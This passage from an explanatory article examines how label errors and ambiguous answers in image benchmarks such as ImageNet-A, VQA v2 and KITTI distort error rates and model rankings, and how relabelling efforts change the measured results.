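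The formula also explains why reviews of the best models find that so many apparent mistakes are not real errors. Wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's apparent mistakes, but 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but many of the wrong labels still count against them.

### ImageNet-A and disputed answers

The effect depends on how a dataset's builders choose its pictures. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, drawn from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's selection rule to ordinary ImageNet pictures from those classes, it kept only 2.3% of them. After a selection that strict, about 60% of the remaining pictures would normally have wrong labels, but Guo found that 24% did.

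The restriction to 200 classes explains the difference. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% of the pictures remained and 28% of their labels were wrong. The restriction prevents a classifier from confusing a picture with any of the other 800 classes, which removes counted errors at about the same rate for correctly and wrongly labelled pictures. In the formula, *c* and *f* fall together, so *θ* hardly changes.

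In the real ImageNet-A, the volunteer found that 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. That figure leaves out 60 of the 200 pictures, which the volunteer marked as unclear. The error rate would be 7% if all 60 of those labels were right and 37% if all were wrong, so the comparison with ImageNet depends on what the unclear pictures show.

Choosing questions because machines get them wrong can also collect questions on which people disagree. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures, each with answers from ten people. The most common answer is the official one, and Guo calls that answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people gave it. For the question "What is this man doing?", the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people gave. Others wrote "examining", "science" and "fixing something".

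Guo tested six vision-language models on 50,000 of the questions:

| Questions | Disputed official answers |
|---|---|
| All questions | 19% |
| Missed by one model (median) | 44% |
| Missed by three models (median) | 59% |
| Missed by all six | 66% |

The 66% measures human disagreement, not label error, because a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. Guo accepted only the official answer, while the usual VQA scoring gives full credit for any answer that at least three people wrote. Under that more generous rule, the disputed share of the questions that all six models missed was higher, at 77%. Little disagreement on yes-or-no questions meets the definition, because if all ten people answer yes or no, at least five must give the same answer.

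AdVQA is a counterexample. Its builders also kept questions that fooled models, but only 10.5% have a disputed answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Before accepting a question, the builders had other people check that the picture contained the answer. Guo suggests that this check removed the ambiguous questions, but he had predicted the opposite result and offered this explanation only after seeing the actual one.

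The AdVQA result suggests that the CATS4ML organisers could have reduced the share of ambiguous pairs, which was 38.5%, by having a few people check each pair before accepting it, though they would have lost the pairs that showed how people disagree.

### Objects that nobody labelled

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. Missing reference labels are another kind of error that affects its score. If the detector finds a pedestrian whom nobody labelled, the test counts the detection as a false alarm.

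Penquitt and colleagues searched four well-known collections for missing objects. People marked every object they could see in repeated passes, and others drew the boxes before raters voted on each object's class. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. They then scored six detectors on the old and new labels, counting an object only if its class had at least 80% of the votes. The scores are average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms and badly placed boxes:

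| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that model rankings stayed largely stable. That is fair for COCO, where two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, but not for KITTI, where Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first.

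The first three detectors in the table can look for any object a user names. The other three had learned from KITTI's own labels, which leave out many small and distant objects. They had apparently learned to ignore those objects too, which improved their results on the old labels but worsened them on the new ones.

Some of the change comes from a difference in the task, not from mistakes in KITTI. Its makers marked some crowded or distant areas as "don't care" regions and did not label the objects in them individually. The new labels include everything people could see there. The old rule might be a better fit for a car's detector that only needs to detect nearby traffic.

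The new labels also record the vote shares, so the researchers could test whether a detector is uncertain about the same objects as people are. Their new measure, average similarity, scores each prediction as one minus the total variation distance between the vote shares and the detector's probabilities, rather than as right or wrong.

On COCO, Grounding DINO had the highest average similarity. But on the objects each detector correctly located, Faster R-CNN's probabilities were closest to people's votes, with an average difference of 0.25 compared with 0.38 for Grounding DINO. So the detector that finds the most objects doesn't necessarily have the probabilities that best match people's uncertainty.

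### How many pedestrians are missing?

Even with vote shares, the number of label errors depends on the cutoff researchers choose. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) examined the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI pictures with a procedure called REC✓D (pronounced "rechecked").

Raters answered the question "Is this a pedestrian?" in two parts. Eleven people judged whether each box contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. If 90% saw a human and 80% saw someone standing or walking, the probability of a pedestrian was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Boxes with a lot of disagreement got 11 more votes on each question.

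The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The number of errors depended on the required probability and on the size of the people counted:

| Pedestrians counted | Missing | Badly fitting box | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 179 | 49% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, probability at least 0.8, outside "don't care" regions | 183 | 110 | 25% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 0.8, outside "don't care" regions | 63 | 87 | 14% |

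(The error rate is the number of errors divided by the errors plus the 896 original labels.)

The paper gives the range as 24.6% to 49% and calls the lower figure a minimum. Its counts for larger pedestrians give 14%, so the true minimum depends on which people a detector needs to detect. Each of the three rates is defensible for a different question, and a rate reported without its threshold would be hard to interpret.

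Corrections can also introduce errors, and in some cases low-quality checking added more than it removed. In the cheapest check, 11 people judged only whether the object was a pedestrian, and this introduced several hundred more errors than the more careful checks. With few votes, chance can determine whether a borderline box falls above or below the threshold.

### When corrections change accuracy or rankings

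Much of the apparent gain from corrected labels can come from the scoring rule. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. For 32% of the pictures in that half, every accepted answer is wrong.

Under a lenient rule, he accepted both the original label and the classes that ReImageNet had found, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under a strict rule, he accepted only the classes that were in the picture and left out pictures with no ImageNet class. On the remaining pictures, the same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance.

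The strict rule corrects errors in both directions. The model gained points on 26% of the pictures originally marked wrong and lost points on 13% of those originally marked right, because its answers had matched wrong labels. The lenient rule can only add points, as can a review that checks only apparent mistakes. The order of the 103 models changed little under the strict rule, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

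Correcting labels changes a comparison between models more when the models were trained differently. Volkov and colleagues found that ReImageNet raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, but that of multimodal language models by 5% to 6%. In an earlier test on 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues found gains of up to 10.8% for multimodal models, which substantially narrowed their gap with the classifiers. Classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned some of its labelling patterns, so they score higher when the test labels follow the same patterns. The KITTI detectors had the same advantage until the labels changed.

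Some of these gains come from accepting several labels, so the new scores are not directly comparable with ten years of single-label results. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on cropped pictures that each contain one labelled object, so that each picture again has only one right answer.

Correcting labels can reverse a conclusion about a whole group of models. Guo examined 22 models that match pictures with text and had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. On the original ImageNet-Hard answers, they scored on average 3.7 points below what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. On the corrected answers, they scored 2.1 points above the prediction. But they remained below it on the half that people had corrected. AI judges had supplied the other corrections, partly from labels that a similar model had proposed. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that these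 models are more robust.

Testers can sometimes rank two machines without settling the ambiguous pairs. Suppose machine A makes 18 errors on the 60 clear pairs in the earlier example, and machine B makes 24. With the 40 ambiguous pairs included, A's error rate is between 18% and 58% and B's is between 24% and 64%, so the ranges mostly overlap.

But if the two machines give the same yes or no answer on 36 of the ambiguous pairs, they are either both right or both wrong about each of those, so the gap between their error counts stays the same. Only the other four pairs can change it, so A makes between two and ten fewer errors than B, whatever the right answers are.
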